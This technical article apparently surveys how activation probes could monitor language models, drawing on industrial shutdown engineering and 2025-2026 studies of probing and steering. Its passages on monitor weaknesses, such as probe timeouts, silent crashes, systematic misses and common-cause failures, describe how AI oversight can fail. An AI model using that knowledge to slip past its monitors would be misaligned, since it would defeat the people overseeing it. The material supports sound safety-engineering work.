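# Detection without repair as a design basis for AI monitoring systems

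## What detection without repair means

Detection without repair is a way of designing safety systems in which a detector monitors for faults. When it detects one, the system does not try to fix it immediately, but switches to a state its designers chose in advance as harmless, and people deal with the cause later. Industrial plants shut down this way. In an AI system, the detector monitors a language model's internal computations. When it fires, the system replaces the model's answer with a refusal or hands over to another model or a person. The approach has no single founding paper. It combines the functional-safety literature, the engineering standards behind shutdown systems, with experiments on language models from 2025 and 2026.

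In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a small open language model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, on medical triage, using 400 patient messages and case descriptions. The model had to say whether each one contained a clinical hazard and what to do about it, from calling 911 to routine follow-up. Physicians judged that 144 contained a hazard, and the model's written answers identified 65 of those. But a simple classifier using the model's internal activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly.

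In a live service, that classifier's score would be available before the first word of the reply, because it depends only on the incoming message. When a message describes an emergency and the score is high, but the model is about to reply with reassurance, the service can change the model's internal numbers in the hope that the reply becomes a warning, or it can hold the reply and pass the message to a nurse. Basu and colleagues tried the first approach, which corrected at most 19 of the 79 hazards this model had missed, and suggested the second as a complement.

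### The vocabulary of shutdown

A *design basis* is the stated set of faults and conditions that a system is designed to handle. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it in its 2022 glossary as the range of conditions and events "taken explicitly into account in the design" of a facility, so that the facility can withstand them without exceeding authorized limits. For the triage monitor, a design basis might read "missed emergencies in English-language messages from adult patients". The designers would then need evidence that the monitor detects missed emergencies in those messages, and would make no claim about messages in Spanish.

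A *safe state* is a condition chosen in advance in which the hazard cannot develop further. Stopping does not always produce one. Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state?* points out that in industrial plants, some safe states exist only while the process keeps running. Similarly, when the triage service holds back a false reassurance, the patient is protected only if somebody reads the held message. But refusing a request to write malware is usually enough.

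A *trip* is an automatic move to the safe state after a detector crosses its threshold. A *demand* is an event that requires the protection system to act, such as a real emergency that the model is about to let pass. A trip with no hazard present is a *spurious trip*. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for process plants, IEC (2003), lists "spurious trip failure" as another name for a safe failure, one that cannot leave the protection system in a hazardous state. That label covers only the protection system, not the problems the interruption causes for everyone else.

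The *fallback* is what the system does instead of delivering a flagged output. In robotics and other control engineering, a simpler, more conservative controller with well-understood safety properties often takes over. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that systems built on large general-purpose models typically lack verified fallbacks of this kind, with formal rules for when to switch. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) had already proposed pairing a complex AI component in a car with a simpler monitor that triggers a move to a safe state, under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard.

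*In-place correction* means changing the faulty computation or output so that the same model continues with a right answer. A system can attempt this by altering the model's internal numbers or by inserting a reminder into the text while the model is still writing. Detection without repair still allows people to repair the model later, for example by retraining it, because that is not in-place correction.

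### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, each vector has 3,584 entries and passes through 28 layers. Each layer computes an update to each token's vector, using information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the update to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score for each of the roughly 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary. It uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

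The model's *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes. A 200-token message from a patient produces about 20 million of them in the residual stream alone (200 × 28 × 3,584) before the model has written anything. Training shaped these numbers, and no programmer assigned any of them the meaning "emergency". Any information the model has extracted from the message is spread across many of them.

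### What a probe computes and what steering changes

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations to detect some property, such as error or harmful intent. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the activation vector h at one layer and computes a score:

s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and b is a constant. If h had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, the score would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0, the probe would flag the case. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples until hazardous cases score high and harmless ones low, but doesn't change the language model. Basu and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens of the message and squeezed the score into a range from 0 to 1, which changes the scale but nothing essential.

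What the system does when a score exceeds the threshold is a separate decision. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, whose findings informed the probes that Google runs in its Gemini models, write that the system can then run a mitigation instead of continuing to generate. For the mitigation to come in time, the system needs the score before the text reaches the user. In the serving tests in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), each token reached the user only after its probe score was available. The software library described in *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) lets a probe abort a request before the next token. It also requires the operator to choose whether to block the text or let it through if the probe times out.

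*Steering* uses the same activations in the other direction. During generation, the operator replaces h with

h + αv

where v is a direction and α sets how hard to push. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes the usual procedure, adding a scaled vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model writes. Basu and colleagues took v from the difference between two averages: the activations in cases where the model had caught the hazard, minus those in cases where it had missed.

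A good probe does not guarantee good steering. Steering changes the probe's score from s to s + α(w·v). In the small example, v = (−1, 0, 0) and α = 1 lower the score from 0.6 to −0.2, and the alarm stops. As long as w·v is not zero, some α will always stop the alarm, but whether the answer improves depends on what the later layers do with the altered vector. A probe can detect a fault from any pattern that accompanies it, while steering has to change a pattern that the model uses to produce its answer. So the absence of an alarm at the steered layer is no evidence that the correction worked.

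The probe doesn't depend on the model's written answer, but it does depend on the model's activations, so it is only partly the "independent safety monitor" that Basu and colleagues say it could be. If the activations don't encode the hazard, the answer is wrong and the probe can't detect the hazard. Safety engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause defeats several protections at once.

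### Counting hits and false alarms

Any detector can go wrong in two ways, and one table holds both. Treat the triage model's written answer as a detector of hazards. Basu and colleagues counted:

| | Answer reported a hazard | Answer reported none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 65 | 79 | 144 |
| No hazard | 40 | 216 | 256 |

The *true positive rate* is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, here 65 of 144, or 45%. The rest are misses. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 40 of 256, or 16%. Both rates depend on how one reads the answers. They come from the study's search for fixed phrases such as "call your doctor". In a broader search, which also allowed for advice given in the third person, the model flagged 105 of the 144 hazards, or 73%.

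A probe gives a score instead of a yes or no, and lowering the threshold for flagging a case catches more bad cases but also raises more false alarms. *AUROC* summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad case scores above a random good one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the 144 hazards with each of the 256 harmless cases makes 36,864 pairs, and the triage probe's AUROC of 0.982 means that it scored the hazard higher in about 36,200 of them.

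Basu and colleagues subtract the model's 45% from the probe's 98.2% and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behavior. Those two percentages measure different things, but their other figures allow a fairer comparison. The probe classified 385 of the 400 cases correctly, so even if all 15 errors were missed hazards, it caught at least 129 of 144, or about 90%. That is still higher than the rate for the written answers on either reading of them.

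A more serious worry is that the near-perfect score of 0.982 may partly reflect writing style. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that had learned only to tell the two sources apart would reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

The triage probe detects a hazard in the message. The error occurs only when a reassuring answer follows, and predicting it directly looks much harder. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model was about to get a trivia question wrong. On an instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same generation and size, the probes' AUROC before the first answer token was 0.63. The premise that models carry detectable signs of their own errors is therefore well supported for some faults but weakly supported for others, so a design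 basis needs to specify which faults it covers.

### Two forms of the thesis

The strong form of the thesis is that operators should never try to correct a monitored model in place. Once the probe fires, the system discards the flagged answer and uses the fallback, however promising a fix might look. The moderate form allows correction, but the operator's argument that the service is safe must still hold if every attempted correction fails.

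Under the moderate form, the triage service could steer the model and show the new reply to the nurse as a draft. It could not send the steered reply straight to the patient and deduct the expected rescues from its estimate of missed emergencies. Under the strong form, it would not steer at all. That rule is simple to check and avoids corrections that spoil right answers, but it also rules out fixes that work. One class of errors that a system can correct reliably, with a dependable check on the result, would be enough to refute the strong form as a general rule, but not the moderate form. Refuting the moderate form would require showing that in-place correction works across a whole stated design basis, with a failure rate known well enough to include in the safety claim.

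*Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Ruddell, 2026) already has a category for the situation the thesis describes. It classifies pairings of model and task as Governable (errors are detectable in time and correctable), Monitor Only (detectable but not correctable), Steer Blind (correctable, but with no signal for when to act) or Ungovernable (neither), and prescribes human approval or blocking for Monitor Only. The evidence covers six models of at most 7 billion parameters. Only two were fully classified, and neither was Monitor Only. Ruddell also sells assessments of this kind. The triage experiment fits the category better than anything in Ruddell's own data. Roy and colleagues, who likewise tested nothing above 7 billion parameters, also concluded that in practice a system that can detect errors but not correct them needs to abstain or respond in some other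 way when it detects one.

### A running case

Later calculations use an imaginary service with illustrative numbers. It receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a probe scores each request before any answer goes out. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are actually harmful, is therefore one in 10,000. Hazards made up 36% of the triage study's cases and 6% of its real patient messages, so a detector that looks good in that study would face a very different mix in this service. The service also needs its protection far more often than a plant does. The IEC criteria for protection that acts on demand normally apply only to functions that face a demand no more than about once a year, while this service faces 100 a day.

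## How process plants respond to a detected fault

A process plant spends most of its time correcting errors in place. A controller measures the pressure in a vessel, compares it with the intended value, moves a valve to close the gap and repeats. The shutdown system exists for the occasions when this correction fails. Goteti (2020), in *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511*, a training course from the equipment maker Honeywell, works through one such occasion. A vessel normally runs at 3 bar, and its limit is 5. Then the control valve sticks open and the pressure climbs:

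| Pressure | What acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 bar | Ordinary controller | It adjusts the control valve to hold the pressure here |
| 3.5 bar | Alarm | An operator looks for the cause and intervenes by hand |
| 3.75 bar | Safety instrumented system | A separate shutdown valve closes |
| 4.0 bar | Relief valve | It opens mechanically and lets the pressure out |
| 5.0 bar | (vessel's limit) | Above this, the vessel may rupture |

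Engineers call these *layers of protection*. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university course text, describes the layers that come after the relief valve in a similar event. If gas leaks, detectors trigger an emergency shutdown that removes sources of ignition, followed by firefighting and evacuation.

In Goteti's example, control fails once in ten years, and the trip and the relief valve each fail once in 100 demands. If every rupture leads to ignition, an explosion happens 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years, which just meets the target.

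That multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. The alarm gets no credit in it because it comes from the same controller whose failure started the event. Since 2016 the process industry's standard has explicitly limited such credit. According to *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016), a plant may claim that an ordinary control system reduces a risk by at most a factor of 10, unless the control system itself meets the standard. If that system's own failure started the event, the plant may count it as a protection layer only once.

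Goteti also shows that two layers can fail together when they share a part. Suppose the controller reduces the risk by a factor of 10 and the trip by a factor of 100, for a combined factor of 1,000. If each has its own valve and the controller's valve sticks open, the trip still reduces the risk by a factor of 100. If they share a valve and it sticks open, the combined factor drops to 1. This is a common-cause failure, and a probe is also exposed to this kind of failure.

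Some industries cannot separate control from protection. Lundteigen notes that railway signalling has no separate control system, because a failure of normal operation can immediately lead to a loss of safety. Designers have to build the whole system to the standard of a safety system, usually the strictest one. The separation used in process plants therefore depends on having something simple that can stop the process from outside.

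### Inside the trip

A *safety instrumented system* uses electrical or electronic equipment to detect a hazardous event and bring the process to a safe state. It has three parts. The sensor, here a pressure transmitter, turns pressure into an electric current. The logic solver, a dedicated computer, compares that current with the trip threshold. The final element, here the shutdown valve, acts on the process. In an AI monitor, the probe is the sensor, the rule that compares its score with a threshold is the logic solver, and the refusal or handover is the final element.

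The logic solver closes the shutdown valve when the pressure is high, without diagnosing the cause. A stuck valve, a blocked outlet and a mistyped set point would all produce the same high-pressure signal, and closing the shutdown valve is the right response to each. This makes the function simple enough to test. Correcting the fault would require a diagnosis, and a different action for each diagnosis.

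Most trips work by removing energy. Compressed air holds the shutdown valve open against a spring. When the process pressure passes 3.75 bar, the logic solver cuts the current to a small electric valve, the air escapes and the spring closes the shutdown valve. Engineers call this *de-energise-to-trip*. Its advantage is that a power cut, a broken wire or a lost air supply also closes the valve, but this causes more spurious trips.

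People often call such designs "fail-safe", but in *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast* Marszal rejects the phrase as meaningless in engineering. He is a consultant who has contributed since 1994 to the ISA committee that works on these standards. Removing energy makes some failures harmless, but others remain as dangerous as before, such as a spring-loaded valve jamming open. Tripping on loss of energy is also the wrong choice in some places. A hydrocracker, a refinery reactor that runs at high pressure, has a valve that vents the reactor if the reaction runs away. Opening it damages equipment and sends a huge amount of flammable material to the flare, so many designers hold it closed with a spring and open it with air pressure. This design, called *energise-to-trip*, also requires the plant to detect broken circuits and raise an alarm if the air or power fails.

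AI services face the same choice when a probe times out. They can block the text, which corresponds to de-energise-to-trip, or let it through, which corresponds to energise-to-trip. Letting it through is defensible only if something else reports that the probe is down.

After a trip, the valve normally stays closed even when the pressure returns to 3 bar. An automatic restart could create a new hazard, so Marszal advises operators to find out what happened and then reset the equipment one item at a time. The exception is equipment that becomes dangerous if it stays in its safe state for too long. A manual reset is a small burden for a plant that trips once in several years. A service that receives 100 harmful requests a day can't stop to investigate each one, so it has to limit its trips to single requests or accounts and investigate them in batches.

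### How much time there is

*Process safety time* is the time between a failure in the process and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function doesn't act. Suppose that in Goteti's example the pressure rises by 0.05 bar per second once the valve has stuck, the relief valve also fails, and the vessel ruptures at 5 bar (these numbers are invented). The process safety time is then 40 seconds. The pressure reaches the trip threshold after 15 seconds, so the transmitter, logic solver and shutdown valve have 25 seconds in total to act. The operator has 5 seconds between the alarm and the trip, which is too short to be useful.

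Specifications therefore include a time limit. The IEC's 2003 guidance, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued as *Functional Safety* (2008), gives the example of a function that has to close a particular valve within 5 seconds when a vessel reaches 100 bar. A chatbot's monitor has to act before the user reads the harmful text, and an AI agent's monitor has to act before the agent's command runs. If each token is held until its probe score is ready, as in the serving tests by Alfano and colleagues, the score always arrives in time, but the user waits longer.

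### When the protection equipment is defective

In the cases so far, the hazard was in the process and the protection worked. Engineers also use "fault detection" to mean finding a defect in the protection equipment itself, when the pressure may be normal. High pressure requires a trip, but a broken transmitter removes a layer of protection that the plant may not need for years, so it calls for a decision about how long the plant may run without that layer.

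Some defects are easy to see. A working transmitter sends between 4 and 20 milliamps, with a small margin on either side. Many transmitters drop to 3.7 milliamps when they detect an internal failure, and no real pressure produces that value. But a transmitter that has frozen at a reading of 3 bar sends a normal signal, and its failure is dangerous because it would keep reporting 3 bar while the vessel burst. Technicians need a *proof test* to find that defect. In the procedure that Lundteigen describes, they isolate the transmitter, apply pressure up to the trip threshold and check that the logic solver registers it. A probe can likewise return no score, or it can return plausible scores that have lost their meaning since the last update to the model.

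The rules for such defects are in IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, which adapts the general standard IEC 61508. The current Part 1 is the 2016 text with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026), and its requirements on detected faults are in clause 11.3 (IEC, 2017, contents page). These requirements filled about two pages in the 2003 edition. Marszal says in a spoken commentary that the few sentences of the 2016 clause convey the same information.

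When a dangerous fault in the safety system is detected by any means, "compensating measures shall be taken to maintain safe operation". If the plant can't maintain safe operation, it must take a specified action that achieves or maintains a safe state. The current wording therefore puts continued operation first, provided it is safe, and doesn't require an immediate shutdown for every defect. Marszal adds that a plant may always choose to shut down instead, and that many prefer to.

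A compensating measure replaces the protection that the plant has lost. The most common one is a second or third sensor that already does the same job. Without such a sensor, a person can take over under Marszal's strict conditions. The plan must specify the substitute measurement, who watches it and the value at which that person acts. The person should have no other work and must be able to respond within the process safety time. Nobody could do that in the 40-second example, so the plant would have to shut down. It is tedious but possible to watch a gauge for an hour, and unrealistic to expect someone to do it for 72 hours.

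A plant can sometimes respond to a fault by running at a lower rate instead of shutting down. Refineries burn hydrogen sulfide in a sulfur recovery unit, often adding pure oxygen to the air so the unit can process more. A high-temperature trip protects the catalyst from catching fire. If the trip's temperature sensor fails, shutting the unit down may stop the whole refinery. In Marszal's example, an operator responds to an alarm by shutting off the extra oxygen and continuing on plain air at a lower rate. Because the response depends on the alarm, the standard counts the alarm as part of the safety system, and the alarm has to work even if the ordinary control system has failed.

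All of these arrangements set a deadline for repair. Derbyshire quotes the requirement, new in the second edition, to define how long the safety system may be bypassed for repair or testing while the process runs. According to Marszal, almost everyone uses 72 hours as the repair time. In Goteti's example, a failed transmitter starts a timer, and the shutdown valve closes if the timer runs out before the repair is complete.

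The deadline matters because running without the trip increases risk. Goteti calculates that if the trip is bypassed for 8 hours of a 24-hour day, with only the relief valve as backup, the average risk over that day is about 34 times the target.

In practice, plants fall short of the clause. Marszal complains that engineers often take credit in their calculations for fault alarms that nobody has connected to anything. An AI operator could easily make the same mistake by logging probe timeouts in a file that no one reads.

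### The probability of failure on demand

The undetected defects set how far anyone can trust the trip. Suppose a component fails dangerously and silently at a constant rate λ, and technicians test it at intervals of τ. At time t after a test, the probability that it has already failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. It starts at zero after each test and rises to λτ just before the next. A demand can come at any moment in between, so what counts is the average:

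PFDavg = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

PFD stands for *probability of failure on demand*. With a failure rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in about 114 years, and a test every year (8,760 hours), the PFD is 0.00438. The component would fail to respond to about one demand in 228.

IEC 61508 sorts such figures into four *safety integrity levels* (SIL), with one scale for functions that rarely face a demand and another for those that face demands often or continuously:

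| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A figure of 0.0044 falls in SIL 2, but a system must also meet the standard's requirements for redundancy and for how engineers develop it to qualify for that level.

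The figure also covers only one component, and a trip needs all three of its parts to work. Goteti assumes one silent failure in 100 years for the transmitter, one in 1,000 for the logic solver and one in 10 for an ordinary valve. With yearly tests, their probabilities of failing on demand are 0.005, 0.0005 and 0.05. The total is 0.0555, which is only SIL 1, and the valve accounts for 90% of it. A perfect transmitter would lower the total only to 0.0505, while testing all three parts monthly would lower it to 0.0046. The same applies to an AI monitor. If the nurse fails to read one held message in 20, no improvement in the probe will bring the rate of unhandled emergencies below 5%.

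The formula also shows why the standard can allow a limited time for repair. If diagnostics catch a failure at once and technicians fix it within 72 hours, failures at the same rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour contribute 10⁻⁶ × 72, or about 0.00007. If they go undetected until the yearly test, they contribute about 60 times as much.

But λτ/2 doesn't apply to a probe's misses, because it describes hardware that wears out at random. A probe misses certain inputs because of what it learned, and it will miss the same inputs again. Safety engineers call this a *systematic failure*, one with a fixed cause that only a change to the design or procedures can remove. Goteti states that no mathematical model for such failures exists. Operators therefore have to measure a probe's miss rate on examples, and the accuracy of the result depends on how closely those examples match real traffic. The triage probe from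 the first section missed at most 15 of 144 hazards. That upper bound, treated as a probability of failure on demand, is 0.104, which is slightly too high for the weakest level.

### Constant demand

The figures for failure on demand apply only to what IEC 61508 calls *low-demand* functions, which have at most one demand a year. Functions with more frequent demands are *high-demand*, and Lundteigen's examples are emergency stops on machines and emergency brakes. A third category, *continuous mode*, covers functions that keep the process safe as part of normal operation, such as train signalling. For most purposes it has the same requirements as high-demand mode.

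The boundary matters because it separates cases where a test usually reveals a defect first from cases where a real demand does. If a plant tests its trip every year and needs it once every ten years, technicians will usually find a stuck valve before the trip is needed. In the imaginary service with 100 harmful requests a day, a demand arrives every 14 minutes on average. If the monitoring software crashes silently and lets everything through, a harmful request will get through long before the next test, even if the tests are daily. The rate of such incidents is then roughly λ, whatever the test interval. In this mode, the standard therefore uses dangerous failures per hour instead of an average over the test interval.

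AI monitors belong on this side of the boundary. If the service's probe misses 10% of harmful requests, 10 get through each day, or about 0.4 an hour. The weakest safety integrity level requires fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour. To meet that limit, the probe could miss no more than about one harmful request in 400,000. Most harmful replies do less damage than a ruptured vessel, so the service may still be acceptable, but its operator can't take a level from the table and has to work out a tolerable rate of misses from the harm they cause.

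Misses are also harder to learn from in AI monitoring than in a process plant. Everyone notices a ruptured vessel, but a harmful request that the probe missed may leave no trace that anyone looks at, so the same weakness can let similar requests through for months.

Neither standard was written with probes in mind. The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. The IEC lists a clarification about artificial intelligence among the third edition's changes to the standard's scope.

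### Plants that correct the fault and keep running

Some control systems use *active fault-tolerant control*, which detects a fault and compensates for it while the process continues. If the level sensor in a tank fails, the controller can estimate the level by taking the last good reading, adding the measured inflow since then, and subtracting the measured outflow. If a pump fails, the controller can send the flow through another pump.

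Such corrections rely on a model of the plant that must stay accurate during the fault. The level estimate is wrong if the tank leaks. It also drifts. If the inflow meter reads 1% too high on a flow of 10 cubic metres an hour, the estimate will be off by more than 7 cubic metres after 72 hours. In safety systems, substituting even a real measurement from the ordinary control system is "very rare", according to Marszal.

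*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to plan the corrections. The system starts from a fault that a separate monitor has identified. One language-model agent chooses a recovery path from a stored map of the plant's permitted states, and another turns it into commands for valves and pumps. A simulator then runs those commands on a model of the plant that includes the fault, and a validator made mainly of fixed rules checks the result against safety interlocks, operating limits and the allowed recovery time. If a plan fails, the system sends the reasons back to the agents, which try again. If no plan passes in time, a separate safety system takes over.

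On a simulated mixing plant with five kinds of fault, GPT-4.1-mini recovered from the fault in all 50 runs and the older GPT-4o-mini in 41. The published totals, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, evidently each include ten runs without a fault. All nine failures came from two of the faults. When a pump was degraded, GPT-4o-mini kept switching on the pump it was supposed to avoid. When a sensor failed, it often chose a bypass although the normal route still worked. In those two scenarios, feedback led to recovery in fewer than half of the runs that needed correction.

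This is good evidence that in-place correction can work, even with small, outdated models. But the conditions were unusually favorable, because the fault and the permitted states were known and the system could test each plan before using it. The plant was also a simulation, so the experiment can't show what happens when the simulator that checks the plans doesn't match the real equipment. Speed is another limit, since GPT-4.1-mini's runs averaged 33 seconds, and in the 40-second example the trip would have closed the valve after 15.

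Fault-tolerant control corrects a defined class of faults and checks the result, so it counts against the strong form of the thesis as a general engineering rule. It is consistent with the moderate form, because a safety system takes over when correction fails. Using it as a precedent for language models would require a counterpart to the simulator and the fixed rules, that is, some way to tell a corrected answer from a wrong one without trusting the model that produced both.

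Plants constantly repair faults, but the safety claim doesn't depend on a repair succeeding in time. In Goteti's product, 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, the first factor is how often ordinary control fails, much like a language model's base error rate. The other two factors cover what happens after that failure, and neither includes the chance that somebody frees the stuck valve in time. When the transmitter is defective, technicians have 72 hours to repair it, and if they haven't finished by then, the shutdown valve closes.

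## When a detected error can be corrected inside the model

In a plant with fault-tolerant control, engineers work out in advance which pump takes over when another fails. Correcting a language model by steering requires finding the equivalent action among the directions in a space of several thousand dimensions. The obvious candidate is the direction given by the probe's own weights, w. If the probe scores right answers high, pushing the activations along w raises that score faster than a push of the same length in any other direction, but it may do very little to correct the answer.

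### A good detector can be a poor lever

Suppose an activation has only two entries, x and y. The first, x, measures how strongly the model favors the right option, and the later layers use it to pick the answer. The second, y, measures how common the topic was in the training data, and the later layers don't use it. On average, x is 2 higher and y is 1 higher before a correct answer than before a wrong one. But within each group, x varies much more (standard deviation 2) than y (standard deviation 0.25).

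If both groups follow bell curves, the best linear probe is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the two groups' averages, (2, 1), and Σ is the covariance matrix, which in this example contains only the two variances, 4 and 0.0625. Dividing each difference by its variance gives w = (0.5, 16), so the probe relies almost entirely on y:

| Direction | AUROC as a detector | Change in x from a push of length 1 |
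|---|---|---|
| Best probe, (0.5, 16) | 0.998 | 0.03 |
| Mean difference, (2, 1) | 0.81 | 0.89 |

A push along the best probe changes the record of how common the topic was, but not the answer. The mean difference is a much worse detector, but a push of the same size along it moves x about 29 times as far. Even this larger change would have no effect if the later layers used neither entry.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this mismatch in three real models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where I is the identity matrix, for a range of λ values. The result depends on the variances when λ is small and points along the mean difference when λ is large. They scaled every push to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

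The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. For truthfulness, steering along them moved the models towards true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the mean difference. For sentiment, steering along the best probes worked about as well as steering along the mean difference. Since a probe that detects well only sometimes steers well, an operator has to test whether a given probe does both.

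### Three failed attempts

Roy and colleagues already used a difference of means, so the mismatch in the example does not obviously explain their result. They gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, then added each model's direction at six strengths, three forwards and three backwards. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

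The models may not have known many of those answers. Five of the seven got no more than a third of the questions right, and a push along one direction can't supply a name that a model never learned. Roy and colleagues also intervened at only one position, just before the first word of the answer, and at one layer at a time.

The exact zero is also odd, because in other experiments even random pushes turn a few wrong answers into right ones, though mostly where the model chooses from a short list. Roy and colleagues leave open whether the direction has no causal role or their settings were wrong. They report no control in which the same kind of push changed some other behavior, so their intervention may have been too weak or applied in the wrong place.

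In the triage experiment, missing knowledge is a less likely excuse, because the probe could detect the hazards almost perfectly. Basu and colleagues tried several ways of turning that signal into a better answer. One used Steerling-8B, a model that computes through 33,732 named medical concepts, which an operator can turn up or down. The others used Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
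|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts turned down (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts turned down (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Caught-minus-missed direction, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Caught-minus-missed direction, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones, which suggests that any disturbance would have flipped some answers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one concept. Of these features, 3,695 were associated with hazards, but setting the top 20 to their typical values for caught hazards changed no answers. Basu and colleagues suspect that later layers compensated for the change.

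The last row shows the best result. At strength 1, the same direction corrected 5 hazards and lost 5, no better than a random direction, which corrected 7 and lost 7. The gain appeared only with stronger pushes. Basu and colleagues tried nothing stronger than 10, so a stronger push might do better. They ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10, but at strength 5 the random direction did net harm, which is some evidence that the direction mattered.

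Some of the 19 corrections may also have changed only the wording. The broader search mentioned in the first section found that the model had already advised action on about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards. If steering changed "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor", that would count as a correction. Basu and colleagues reply that the search treats steered and unsteered answers alike, but this doesn't show that each counted correction was real.

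Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied errors that the model had shown it could avoid. Llama 3.1 8B answered about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times each. Liu labeled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it contained more than 200 tokens of reasoning and the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. A probe separated overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing "other".

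Liu then tested 29 steering configurations, which varied in direction, layers, position and strength, on 1,273 new questions. None produced a reliable gain. Steering tailored to the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Pushing every answer along the general direction from wrong to right lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

The interventions were strong enough to change between 38% and 56% of the answers in three configurations that Liu examined more closely. Qwen 2.5 7B also showed no reliable gain in nine further configurations.

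Liu calculates that 29 results near zero would be practically impossible if the true gain were 2.5 points. This calculation overstates the case because the configurations share the same questions and use related directions. One of them could still have a true gain of a point or two, but an operator couldn't have identified it from these tests.

### Withholding and voting on the same questions

Liu also used a probe to decide which finished answers to withhold. When the system gave only the highest-scoring 60% of answers, accuracy on those rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. By these figures, the roughly 509 withheld answers included about 298 that were right and 211 that were wrong. The probe's AUROC on these questions was only 0.61, so it sent many right answers to the fallback along with the wrong ones.

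Majority voting did better without withholding any answers. Liu had the model answer each question ten times and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy by 7.4 points to 72.7%. At least one of the ten answers was right for 94.2% of the questions, though this is partly due to guessing among a few options. Voting takes ten times as much computation and can't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. But it still uses the same model to correct errors, and it worked on the questions where steering had failed.

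Liu also achieved a modest gain of 2.8 points by training a small network to shift each activation by an amount that depended on the activation, instead of adding one fixed direction. The network corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. The negative result therefore applies to fixed directions, and better-trained interventions may gain more.

### Corrections that worked

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) describes a task in which the prompt always contains the answer. The prompt pairs six nouns with six action words, adds 256 tokens of code-like distraction, and ends with a question about which action belongs to one of the nouns. The pairs are new in every trial, so the model can't rely on facts learned in training.

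Their probe estimates which of the six words is right. If the model's answer agrees with it, nothing happens. If they disagree, the system takes the average activation for the probe's word, subtracts the average for the model's word, and adds the result, scaled to half the length of the current activation. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 percentage points on average. Six of them show the range:

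| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers kept | Repaired when given the true target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 93% | 94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 89% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 64% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
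| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 94% | 100% |

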